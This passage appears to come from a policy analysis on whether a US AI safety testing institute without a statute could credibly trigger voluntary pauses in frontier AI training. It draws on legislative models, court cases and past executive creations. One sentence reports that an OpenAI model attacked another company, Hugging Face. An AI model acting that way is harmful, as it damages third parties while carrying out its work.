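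*Constitutions and Commitment* (Douglass North and Barry Weingast, 1989) gives the classic historical example. Before 1688, English kings could refuse to repay loans on time, so lenders were wary of them. After the Glorious Revolution, the Crown could no longer change the terms of its loans without Parliament's consent. People were more willing to lend to a king who could not act alone, so government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Similarly, a government that wants developers to stop training on the strength of its word may get more cooperation by giving up some of its freedom to change its mind.

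McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explained the mechanism with a simple model in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). The House, the Senate and the president each have a preferred policy, and each can block a change. (The model leaves out Congress's power to override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber.) If the existing policy lies between their preferred positions, any change makes at least one of them worse off, and that one will block it.

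Suppose strictness towards AI developers runs from 0 to 10 and policy starts at 0. The House prefers 3, the Senate 5 and the president 8, and together they pass a pause law at 4. A new president who prefers 1 then takes office. The president could move an executive order to 1 on the first day, but changing the law requires both chambers, and the Senate, which prefers 5, will refuse to go below 4. The law stays at 4 until an election also changes the Senate. If the Senate came to prefer 2, all three would want a weaker law and would pass one.

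The argument has a serious gap, which the same model can illustrate. Suppose the new president's appointees at the institute carry out the unchanged law as if it required only 1. Both chambers would rather have 4, but the president will veto any bill that restores it. The difficulty of passing laws that protected the law's text now protects the officials who are ignoring it. McCubbins and his co-authors call this policy drift and note that presidents are better placed than Congress to influence it, because presidents can dismiss agency heads and issue orders without anyone's agreement.

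Their remedy is for Congress to constrain the agency before it acts. If lawmakers know exactly what they want, they should write it into the law. If the right policy depends on facts that keep changing, they can fix the procedure, for example by requiring officials to announce a change in advance and justify it with evidence. That gives the law's supporters time to object before the policy changes. Congress can also decide who has to prove what. Drug companies have to prove that a product is safe before they can sell it, whereas when the article appeared, regulators had to prove that a chemical was dangerous before they could stop its sale. In a pause law, Congress would likewise have to decide whether developers must show that safeguards have caught up or officials must show that they haven't.

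Arrangements without a statute may last longer than Moe's theory implies. Feinstein and Nou, in *Strategic Subdelegation*, find that when officials hand their powers down to others in an agency, court doctrine and interest groups can make the arrangement hard to reverse. De Figueiredo uses two game-theory models in which two groups repeatedly compete for office. Each may leave the other's programmes alone because it expects to lose power at some point and wants the same treatment. He finds that, contrary to what earlier scholars had assumed, uncertainty about elections makes this restraint more likely, provided that the gains from cooperation are large enough.

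The institute's testing work could survive in this way, since officials of both parties find it useful. A pause is less likely to survive, because it imposes large costs on a few companies and a new president could please them by ending it. The theory of restraint between parties therefore gives developers less reassurance about a pause than about testing, even though they would need it more for a pause.

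*Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* follows Sweden's executive agencies from 1960 to 2014 and argues that governments often reorganise them to undo the protections that earlier governments built in. This fits Moe and Caldwell's view that a statute gives little insulation in a parliamentary system, where laws are easier to pass because one majority controls both the legislature and the executive. An American statute is harder to undo because its opponents must win control of several institutions at once.

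Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use the figure to warn that a broad federal ban on state AI laws would probably never be reversed. By the same reasoning, a pause law would be just as hard to reverse, but it is also unlikely to pass in the first place.

### What a president can require of companies

Even a durable trigger body needs somebody to obey its findings. The leading case on how far a president can compel private companies is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to halt steel production, so he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the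 power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected such a power when it wrote the 1947 labour law.

Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and "at its lowest ebb" when the president goes against what Congress wants. An order for a developer to halt a training run, issued without a statute behind it, would at best fall into the uncertain category. A law that codified the institute as a purely voluntary body might weaken the president's position, because a court could conclude that Congress had decided to withhold compulsory powers.

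Biden's order shows how presidents try to work within these limits. He relied on the Defense Production Act, rather than claiming an inherent power, to make AI companies report on their models. Critics thought he was stretching the act, and the R Street Institute told a House subcommittee that the order went "well beyond statutory limits" by using a law meant to encourage production as a way to restrict it. Winter and Bullock estimate that the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, and they found that developers did not object to the basic idea. The government still abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the order, so even this minor duty did not outlast the president who ordered it.

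A later order on state AI laws raised the same issue under Trump. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the order directed the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to override state laws although Congress had not given it that authority. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said attempts to fit such broad theories into the commission's founding law "typically fail".

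In practice, though, presidents can often act first and leave others to respond. Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, argue that presidents have the motive and the means to extend their power where the law is unclear, and that Congress and the courts are unlikely to stop them. A response may take years, and by then the president may have achieved much of what he wanted. Their article sets out a theory, and they were still collecting the data to test it. In the steel case, by contrast, the Supreme Court ended Truman's seizure in less than two months. A court could strike down a legally doubtful pause order as quickly if a developer challenged it.

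A more serious difficulty for the argument is that Congress has already given presidents a great deal of power. In 2026 the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed the approval of OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute, then called CAISI, was only peripherally involved. Export controls rest on statutes, so *Youngstown* does not prevent their use, and officials needed no new AI law to hold these models back. But no developer could have planned around that decision, which Transformer attributes to a struggle for influence among people close to the president. The government had the power to stop a company but had made no commitment about when it would start or stop using that power.

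Winter and Bullock are wary of giving presidents more emergency powers. They point to a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over its position in a contract negotiation. They acknowledge that the same powers could be valuable in a real emergency. A developer that has seen these powers used against a competitor will want a law that both lets officials call a pause and limits when they can do so.

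If every frontier developer has agreed to stop when the institute makes a finding, the pause needs no compulsory powers and *Youngstown* does not prevent it. The case matters when a company refuses to join or breaks its word, because the institute cannot make that company stop, and the companies that did stop fall behind it. *Youngstown* therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a pause covering unwilling companies needs a basis in statute, which may be an existing one.

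### Who can sue when a finding does not come

Biden's 2023 order on AI and Trump's January 2025 replacement both end with a standard clause stating that the order does not create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law". Courts usually apply such clauses as written. If a president ordered the institute to report by a set date whether a limit had been reached, and it did not, a developer waiting for the report could complain to the White House or the press but would have little chance of enforcing the order in court.

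Congress can create a duty that courts will enforce, as they did when Nixon tried to close the Office of Economic Opportunity. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions, also lets courts order an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed.

But a statute does not automatically provide this protection. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a court can compel only a specific action that the law requires the agency to take. A judge could enforce almost nothing in a law that told the institute to "promote" safe AI or develop voluntary standards, but could enforce a requirement to publish a finding within 30 days of receiving a developer's test results. Even then, the court would normally order the institute to make a finding without telling it what to find.

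People who sue must also show that they have suffered a concrete injury. A developer that has stopped training and is waiting for permission to resume can easily show this because it loses money every day. A member of the public who thinks the institute should have declared a pause would find it much harder, because the danger from a new model may be serious but uncertain. The right to sue is therefore more useful for enforcing the promise to lift a pause than the promise to call one. It could still persuade more developers to join a scheme, since many would worry about being unable to get out of a pause.

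Courts also hold agencies to their own binding regulations until the agencies properly change them, a principle that goes back to *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). So an agency can bind itself to some extent without a new statute. But it can issue binding regulations only if Congress has given it that power, and the institute has always worked through voluntary guidance and agreements.

### Why developers and staff care how long the institute will last

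If developers expect a new president to end the institute's role, they may think the trigger is too unlikely to hold for a pause to be worth joining. They may also be reluctant to spend money preparing for the institute's tests or to show it their most sensitive work.

Developers have shown little reluctance so far. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute although it had no statute, and they apparently kept to them after Trump revoked Biden's order. But giving access to a model is a small concession, and a developer that will share one with a short-lived office may still refuse to idle its computers on that office's word. No developer has yet had to decide whether to pause on those terms, so the claim that developers would refuse remains a prediction.

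The evidence about staff is more direct, because doubts about the institute's future contributed to Reich's departure. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government cannot quickly replace a lost team in an emergency. Transformer suggests that the stability of a statute might help the institute attract more talent. But some experts have been willing to work there without one. Transformer also reports that the institute is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Christiano, who was still there in 2026.

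Permanence would also leave other obstacles to hiring in place, and the law that made the institute more secure could itself restrict recruitment. According to Winter and Bullock, private companies can pay orders of magnitude more than the government, and federal hiring is outdated and slow. Bullock (2026) wants reforms to hiring and contracting for this reason. Obernolte called the $20 million a year in his own bill "insufficient", Roll Call reported. He also proposed an amendment to remove the bill's limit on the number of technical experts the institute could hire, but withdrew it.

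### A statute can protect a weak mandate too

The main objection to this argument is that Congress may enact the wrong mandate, which would then be as hard to change as a good one. Moe's own work gives reason to expect this. Supporters of a new agency rarely have the votes to design it alone, so they must bargain with people who do not want it to work. Wikisum's *Moe*, graduate students' notes quoting his 1989 essay on bureaucratic structure, records his view that opponents want "structures that work against effective performance" and many chances to appeal and delay. In one of his examples, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, unions burdened the agency with awkward rules to force it to act, while business groups secured a fragmented structure that made it less effective.

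Proposals for the institute have already changed to fit current politics. Young and Cantwell say the new version of their bill reflects Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports codification but wants the institute to focus on standards, MeriTalk reported. Transformer observes that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier developers is now legally obliged to listen to the institute. If Congress passes a law on these terms, the institute will be secure but will still have no duty to declare a pause. Adding that duty later would require another law, which opponents could block at every point where they could block a repeal.

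Even a strong mandate can become outdated. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated only models costing more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in summer 2024, but the governor vetoed it. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model of R1, an advanced reasoning model. If the bill had become law, the state would have needed another law to change the $100 million threshold. Given Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning, a pause tied to a fixed level of perplexity could fail in a similar way.

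Winter and Bullock reply that a law should leave such definitions to an agency, which can update them faster than a legislature can. They acknowledge the drawback that startups would be less sure the law will never reach them. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had left the definition to an agency, and the drafters probably added the fixed figure to reassure startups. A pause adds another risk, because officials who can redefine the limit can also move it when a company is about to cross it. Kydland and Prescott warned against this kind of discretion. The best compromise is probably for Congress to fix the duty to make a finding, the deadline and the consequences, and to let the institute revise its measurements only through a slow public procedure. Like the procedures McCubbins and his co-authors describe, this one would use delay to protect the original bargain.

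Another reply is that a weak statute is better than none, because Congress can build on it. Bullock told Transformer that legislation often comes in short bursts after long periods of inactivity, and that a frightening incident could produce sudden interest in "beefing up" the institute. Expanding an established body with experienced staff would be easier than creating a new one. This is a good argument for codifying the institute soon, but a developer deciding now whether to join a pause cannot rely on a power that Congress might grant after a future incident.

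Some opponents object to codification because they expect it to lead to a stronger institute. Townhall's *Schumer's Misguided Plan to Hand AI Regulation to the Administrative State* (2024), an opinion piece, quotes the legal scholar Kristian Stout's warning that the institute could become "a de-facto regulatory authority", and adds that it might be safe from congressional oversight. Bullock admits he cannot promise that officials will never abuse new powers. He and Winter would guard against abuse by keeping agencies responsive to Congress and the White House. But that responsiveness would also give a president a way to influence the institute's findings, even when those findings can halt a company's work.

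## The case that a body without a statute can support limited commitments

The opposing view starts from the institute's survival after Biden's AI order was repealed. In October 2024 a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation told TechCrunch that a president who repealed the order would dismantle the institute. Trump repealed the order three months later, but the institute went on testing models, and in June 2025 the same group welcomed the renamed body as a continuation of the old one. On this view, an office lasts because people in power find it useful, and its legal footing matters much less. For a developer considering a pause, the institute also only has to do its job until that pause ends.

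### What the institute's supporters have said

Signs of continuity appeared even before the renaming. In May 2025, an early draft of the press release gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). A year later, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described it in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* as "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump". Michael Kratsios has instead stressed the break, and he celebrated the replacement of the safety institute at a House hearing, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). But he also wants the renamed body to have more money, so he evidently values its work.

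Ted Budd, a Republican senator, defended the institute in June 2026 after reports that officials had told it to stop publishing its findings. In a letter to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Budd (2026) wrote that its experts had become a trusted resource for American developers and that its public tests of Chinese models helped businesses avoid unsafe ones. He asked the administration to let the institute continue its work and publish it where possible.

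Developers have asked for funding for the institute. Anthropic signed a letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) that urged senators to give NIST an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. Two months later, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* encouraged the administration to keep investing in the institute.

None of these supporters proposes that the institute trigger a pause, and several want a statute. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed the letter from the Information Technology Industry Council and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) that asked Congress to authorize the institute. OpenAI wants Congress to make it permanent. Budd does not mention a statute. Their statements are good evidence that the institute is useful to influential people, but they do not show that a statute is unnecessary.

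None of them claims that usefulness would also keep the office reporting honestly when its report would stop a company's work, but the argument for pause commitments depends on that claim.

### How an office survives without a statute

NIST, the institute's host, protects it from neglect. NIST is more than a century old and has its own statute, buildings, payroll and power to sign research agreements. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026, including $10 million for the institute, according to a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Anyone looking for cuts would gain little by closing the institute, since that would save only about half of one per cent of NIST's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that when the institute lost its director in 2026, the head of NIST took over as the institute's acting director. The institute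 also continues to issue guidance through NIST, which is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. But NIST's director answers to the Commerce Secretary and the president, so NIST offers much less protection if either of them turns against the institute.

Political support should make such hostility less likely. In August 2026 Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, pressed Lutnick about the lack of a permanent director and the halt to publication, which Budd, a Republican, had raised two months earlier. The number of companies with a stake in the institute has grown too. The Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* reports that the institute announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It also cites a Politico report that the government had renegotiated the older agreements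 with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Trump's directives. Shortly before he renamed the institute, Lutnick described the appeal of such an office. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him saying that people want somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and promising that the government would not regulate the answer.

This support has not produced much money. The institute received $10 million in each of three consecutive fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, although Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million. No frontier developer signed the 2026 funding letter. Supporters who praise the institute but don't help fund it may not try very hard to save it.

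Another reason to keep the institute is that its expertise would be hard to rebuild. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that doing all of the institute's tasks properly would cost up to $84 million, including $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards. Kratsios told a House hearing in July 2026 that such experts are hard to recruit, which supports Winter and Bullock's warning that a lost team would take years to replace. At the same hearing, Obernolte pointed out that OpenAI had just disclosed that one of its models had attacked another company, Hugging Face.

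But the government could turn to other testers, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and private evaluators such as METR, and as they improve, a president loses less by closing the institute. The staff's expertise also gives a president more reason to keep them than to listen to them. Transformer reports that the institute tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced the company to take it offline, and that the institute's evaluation seems to have had little influence on the decision.

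Reputation might make officials more honest, because the institute deals with the same companies repeatedly. Suppose that officials would gain g by suppressing one unwelcome finding, and that companies would respond by withdrawing cooperation worth v a year to the government. If officials care about the next T years, honesty pays when

vT > g, which is the same as T > g/v.

With illustrative values of g = 3 and v = 2, officials do better by being honest as long as they look more than a year and a half ahead. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so officials who care only about this presidency would become unreliable around July 2027. Companies that foresee this may become guarded earlier, which would make their cooperation less valuable and officials unreliable even sooner. Career staff at NIST look further ahead because they expect to work with the same companies under the next president.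 Reputation therefore offers more protection if career staff control the findings than if political appointees do.

Developers also have reputations to protect. In September 2026, the heads of four leading AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, then effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know the proposal had been a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Anyone who wants to hold the companies to their word can now quote his challenge.

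### Commitments that end within one presidential term

The simplest way to protect a commitment from the next president is to complete it before the current one leaves office. The voluntary safety accord that six companies signed with Trump in September 2026 takes this approach. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the arrangement as self-regulation. The accord may fail because companies ignore it, but its first deadlines do not require anyone to trust a future administration.

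A shorter pause also improves the odds in the earlier calculation, where a one-year pause fell short of the 0.75 threshold once officials had only an 80% chance of making the finding. The mandate has about a 0.97 chance of lasting through a 90-day pause. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.78, which is above the threshold, so the developer joins. If the pause can continue only by a fresh decision every 90 days, the developer never has to rely on the institute for more than 90 days at a time.

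But ninety days may be too short to achieve much. Amodei writes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. A two-year pause that began in December 2026 would end only weeks before the next inauguration, and one that began in the spring of 2027 would run past it. Developers could string shorter pauses together, but they would then depend on the new president to renew them. They might also spend each short pause preparing the next training run, and so make up much of the lost time.

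### A role limited to measuring and reporting

In the weakest role that could still support a pause, the institute would leave every decision to stop with the developers. They would agree on a test and a limit, or each adopt the same ones, and publish them in advance. The institute would run the test on each new model and publish the result. A developer whose model exceeded the limit would stop training or hold back the release, as it had promised, until a later test showed that its safeguards were adequate or a fixed date passed. The institute would need access to the models, competent staff and permission to publish the results, none of which requires new legislation.

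OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for releases. The institute would evaluate the most capable models and recommend ways to reduce their risks, but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". Developers would decide whether to release a model, and would publish the findings and their response. OpenAI wants Congress to make these evaluations compulsory, so its proposal supports giving an institute this role, but not the claim that the institute could fill it without a statute. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further and calls for government authority "to block or deter dangerous deployments".

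Companies have begun to make the promises such a scheme needs. In *The AI policy window is open* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI promises to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Anthropic has already committed to Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators inside each company. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026), Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same and did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

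A public report could also reduce the legal risk of coordination. The risk under competition law falls mainly on companies that agree with each other to hold back. A developer that decides alone to pause when a number published by the government passes a certain level is probably safer, although a promise to pause only if rivals do would look more like an agreement.

State law could give such promises some force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer could write the institute's test into its framework. It could later remove the test, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. This protection comes from a statute, but one that already exists and that a president cannot revoke.

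The scheme needs a rule for what happens when the institute reports nothing. OpenAI proposes letting developers release a model without penalty if the institute misses its deadline. If the same rule applied to pauses, officials could prevent one by doing nothing. Requiring developers to wait until the institute reports would be worse for them, since officials could then delay them indefinitely by doing nothing, and closing the institute would stop every developer. As a compromise, a named private evaluator could run the test if the institute misses its deadline, and every pause could end on a fixed date unless a new result extends it.

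Suppressed findings are harder to work around. If the institute could not publish, it might send each developer its own result and leave the developer to publish it, but rivals would then have to trust one another to publish unfavorable results. The institute would also have to be free to share results with developers. As Budd's letter explains, under a June 2026 executive order the NSA's director decides when to share classified assessments of models' cyber capabilities with developers.

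The right test may not exist either. OpenAI considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade, but admits that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan, concludes that most of what would make the plan work "has yet to be built". A limited role avoids the need for legal powers, but it makes reliable measurement even more important, because developers will have promised to act on whatever number the institute reports.

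### Executive creations that lasted

The White House's review of regulations is the most impressive case of a power created by executive order surviving changes of president. In February 1981 Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12291, which made agencies send their major regulations to the White House budget office with an analysis of costs and benefits. Congress had created the office that did the reviews two months earlier to oversee government paperwork, but its power over regulations came from Reagan's order. Democrats in Congress attacked the reviews as a secretive way to block health and safety rules, and Bill Clinton could have ended them on his own authority. Instead, in September 1993 he replaced Reagan's order with Executive Order 12866, which kept the reviews but limited them to significant rules and added deadlines and disclosure requirements. Later presidents of both parties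 kept the system, and in February 2025 Trump extended it to independent regulatory commissions.

For more than 45 years, reviewers have had the power to delay regulations under an executive order. But they delay the president's own subordinates on the president's behalf, and a president who wants a rule released can overrule them. Clinton kept the reviews because they gave him control over what agencies did in his name. A new president inherits that control and has little reason to give it up.

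Harry Truman created the NSA with a secret memorandum in October 1952, to bring the armed forces' interception of foreign communications under one director. Congress did not pass a law on the agency's staff and secrecy until 1959. In the 1970s a Senate investigation revealed that the agency had collected Americans' telegrams and monitored their calls, and Congress responded by restricting surveillance rather than closing the agency. The NSA has lasted partly because it gives every president intelligence that nobody else can supply, using equipment and skills that would take years to replace. Secrecy also helped it survive, because few people outside the government knew enough to campaign against it.

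The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers to work in poorer countries, had to rely on an executive order for less than seven months before it had a statute. John F. Kennedy established it on 1 March 1961 and paid for it with foreign aid money that Congress had already provided. Volunteers reached Ghana at the end of August, and Kennedy signed the Peace Corps Act on 22 September. By then Congress was voting on a popular programme that was already running and imposed little on any powerful group. The institute has operated for about three years, and bills in both chambers have not yet given it a statute.

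Executive Order 11246 is the closest of the four to a pause trigger because it imposed duties on private companies. The order, which Lyndon Johnson signed in September 1965, prohibited federal contractors from discriminating and required them to take "affirmative action" to ensure fair treatment. The Labor Department could cancel the contracts of companies that refused. In the mid-1980s Attorney General Edwin Meese pressed Reagan to weaken the order, but Reagan left it unchanged. The Labor Secretary had opposed Meese, and so had the National Association of Manufacturers, many of whose members had to comply. Large companies had built their hiring systems around the order and preferred a familiar rule to new uncertainty.

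The order survived ten changes of president, and Trump kept it throughout his first term. He revoked it on 21 January 2025, the day after he returned to office, but let contractors follow the old rules for another 90 days. Their duties towards veterans and disabled workers, which the same Labor Department office enforced, remained law because Congress had enacted them separately in the 1970s.

### Whether a pause trigger resembles them

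These cases are well known because they lasted for decades or became law, so they show that an executive creation can survive but not how often one does. Presidents kept regulatory review and the NSA because both served whoever held the office. The institute's tests have some of that appeal, especially when they cover Chinese models or cyberattacks. But a pause trigger would limit what the president can do and might force him to defend a finding he dislikes. ABC News lists resistance from Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

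Usefulness to the president can also undermine the institute's independence. ABC News reported in November that some people think bringing the institute's officials closer to Trump would give it more prominence and perhaps more money. But an office that survives by pleasing the White House is in a poor position to tell the White House that a leading American model has crossed a limit.

Johnson's order is better evidence that companies will tolerate an executive constraint, and even defend it. Contractors knew that their competitors faced the same rule, as developers would in a pause that covered all of them. But the cost of compliance was modest and spread over thousands of companies, whereas a pause would impose large costs on a handful of very powerful ones. It also wouldn't bind foreign rivals, and Amodei warns that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects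 will overtake them.

Johnson could also offer federal contracts as an incentive. OpenAI's blueprint proposes that federal agencies refuse to use frontier systems that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation. A president could probably impose much of that by executive order, which would give developers a commercial reason to keep submitting models. The next president could revoke the order as quickly as Trump revoked Johnson's.

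Another difference is that officials reviewed regulations and checked contractors routinely, so agencies and companies learned what to expect. A pause trigger might go unused for years and then be tested for the first time in a crisis. Regular public measurements would give the institute a routine, but a long series of results below the limit would be little evidence of how officials would respond to one above it.

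An institute that only takes measurements is more like the bodies created by executive action that presidents keep, because a president need only tolerate the publication of a number. But once several companies have promised to stop when the number passes a limit, publishing a result above that limit has the same effect as calling a pause, and officials have the same reasons to delay or alter it. Those reasons are weak if the result would hold back one model for 90 days, and much stronger if it would halt training across the industry for a year. A body without a statute could plausibly support a commitment to delay one model while it has a president's goodwill, but none of the four precedents suggests that it could support a year-long halt across the industry.

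## The case that a statute would not be enough

Writing the institute into law would stop a commerce secretary from closing it by announcement. Some scholars of administrative law and the presidency doubt that it would do much more, because a president can make an agency useless without changing its statute.

Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs make this argument most fully in *Structural Deregulation* (2021). By structural deregulation they mean wearing down an agency's capacity to do its job rather than repealing its rules. A president can leave an agency short of staff and without permanent leaders, sideline its experts, spend its resources elsewhere, overload it with busywork and damage its reputation. Opponents can see the repeal of a rule and challenge it in court, but they have much more trouble challenging a long series of staffing and budget decisions. Freeman and Jacobs conclude that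 public law is badly equipped to deal with such decisions.

Adrian Vermeule argues in *Conventions of Agency Independence* (2013) that a legal ban on dismissing an agency's leaders at will is neither necessary nor sufficient for the agency's independence. Congress never expressly protected members of the Securities and Exchange Commission from dismissal, but presidents treated them as protected. An unwritten convention restrained those presidents, and a convention lasts only while people are willing to punish anyone who breaks it.

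A pause is especially vulnerable to this problem because Congress can establish an institute and require it to publish findings by a deadline, but a director who wants to avoid a confrontation can usually call the evidence inconclusive.

### Dismissing the members and leaving posts empty

Congress created the National Science Board in 1950 to oversee the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, the board consists of the NSF director and 24 members whom the president appoints for six-year terms. It must set the foundation's policies and, every two years, report on the state of American science. The president must let the board recommend candidates before appointing a director. According to AAU, an association of research universities, the board also approves major grants and the annual budget submission.

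On 24 April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 sitting members of the National Science Board by email. Trump had appointed seven of them, according to a letter from House Science Committee Democrats (2026). The White House gave no reason until several days later, according to Taylor and McKenzie (2026) in *FYI science policy news*. It then cited *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that limits the powers of officials whom the Senate has not confirmed. Jeff Powell, a Duke law professor quoted in Michigan Public's *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack* (2026), replied that if the ruling applies, dismissing the members "leaves it unaddressed".

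The Democrats called the dismissals legally dubious but conceded that the statute sets no criteria for removing members. Congress had relied on staggered terms, which stop a president from replacing a whole board by waiting for terms to expire but not from dismissing everyone at once. Congress had also dropped Senate confirmation for the board in 2012. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, argues that this change "opened a door" for the White House.

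None of the members appears to have sued. MeriTalk reported that Democrats in both chambers and former NSF leaders demanded that Trump restore the board. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, said he looked forward to seeing whom Trump would choose instead. The seats were still empty in September.

Leaving a post vacant takes even less effort. NSF's last confirmed director resigned in April 2025, and Trump did not announce a nominee until February 2026. A Senate committee scheduled a vote for 18 November 2026, then pulled it amid its chairman's concerns about the nominee, according to SEJ's *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (2026). The acting director plans to leave at the end of the year. If the Senate has not confirmed the nominee by then, NSF's leaders will work closely with the White House to find another acting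 director, according to Zhang's *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (2026). The Senate can reject a nominee but cannot fill the post itself. Quinn's *NSF May Finally Get a Director. Will Anything Change?* (2026) reports that the White House might continue to run the agency whether or not the nominee is confirmed.

Vacancies can stop a commission from acting if it needs a minimum number of members. The National Labor Relations Board needs three of its five members to decide cases. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, only two members remained, and for most of that year the board could not issue decisions.

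### Stopping the money and dispersing the staff

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had a firmer legal basis than many agencies. Kennedy created it by executive order in 1961, but a 1998 law established it as an agency within the executive branch. The law that funded it also barred it from using the money to reorganise or downsize without first consulting Congress.

On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered a 90-day halt to foreign development aid. The State Department soon told contractors and grantees to stop work, and in February officials closed USAID's headquarters and began putting most of its staff on leave. By 10 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced the cancellation of 83% of the agency's programmes. On 28 March he formally notified Congress that the State Department would absorb what remained, and on 1 July USAID stopped running aid programmes, although Congress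 had not repealed the 1998 law.

The courts helped the agency's contractors more than the agency. A district judge ordered the government to pay about $2 billion for work that aid groups had already done, and in March the Supreme Court voted five to four not to block the order. Another judge found that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had probably violated the Constitution in shutting down the agency, but an appeals court suspended that judge's order ten days later. In July a third judge ruled against the unions representing the staff, finding that their complaints belonged before administrative boards.

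The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president withhold appropriated money for 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel it. In late August Trump exploited a gap in the act by asking Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid that would expire when the fiscal year ended about a month later, before the 45 days were up. On 26 September the Supreme Court let him withhold $4 billion of it, on the preliminary view that the act probably prevents aid groups from suing over such decisions.

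Congress had already cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid in July at Trump's request. Senators cannot filibuster a cancellation of this kind, so it needed fewer votes than a repeal of USAID's statute would have.

### Letting the money run out

Congress can disable a statutory body without help from a president. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise Congress on the effects of new technology. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The office produced about 750 studies. Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 and promised to shrink the government. They provided only enough money to shut the office down, and it closed on 29 September 1995.

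The 1972 act is still law. The courts played no part, because they cannot order Congress to fund an office. Supporters have repeatedly tried to revive the office, and in 2019 House appropriators approved $6 million for this, but the final spending law left the money out. Congress instead expanded similar work at the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency.

The model that McCubbins and his co-authors used can explain why it is easier for one chamber to cut funding than to change a statute. Suppose again that the House prefers a strictness of 3, the Senate 5 and the president 8, and that the law is at 4. An election then moves the House to 1. The House cannot change the law alone, so it stays at 4. But suppose the budget is measured on the same scale and falls to 0 unless the House votes to renew it. For a House that prefers 1, a budget of 0 is as good as a budget of 2 and better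 than anything higher. The Senate and the president therefore have to accept 2 or get nothing.

When Congress cannot agree on funding, it often extends the previous year's, which weakens the threat of a lapse. But several institutions must agree to renew a statute's funding, just as they must to repeal the statute, so both are hard to do.

### Moving the staff to other work

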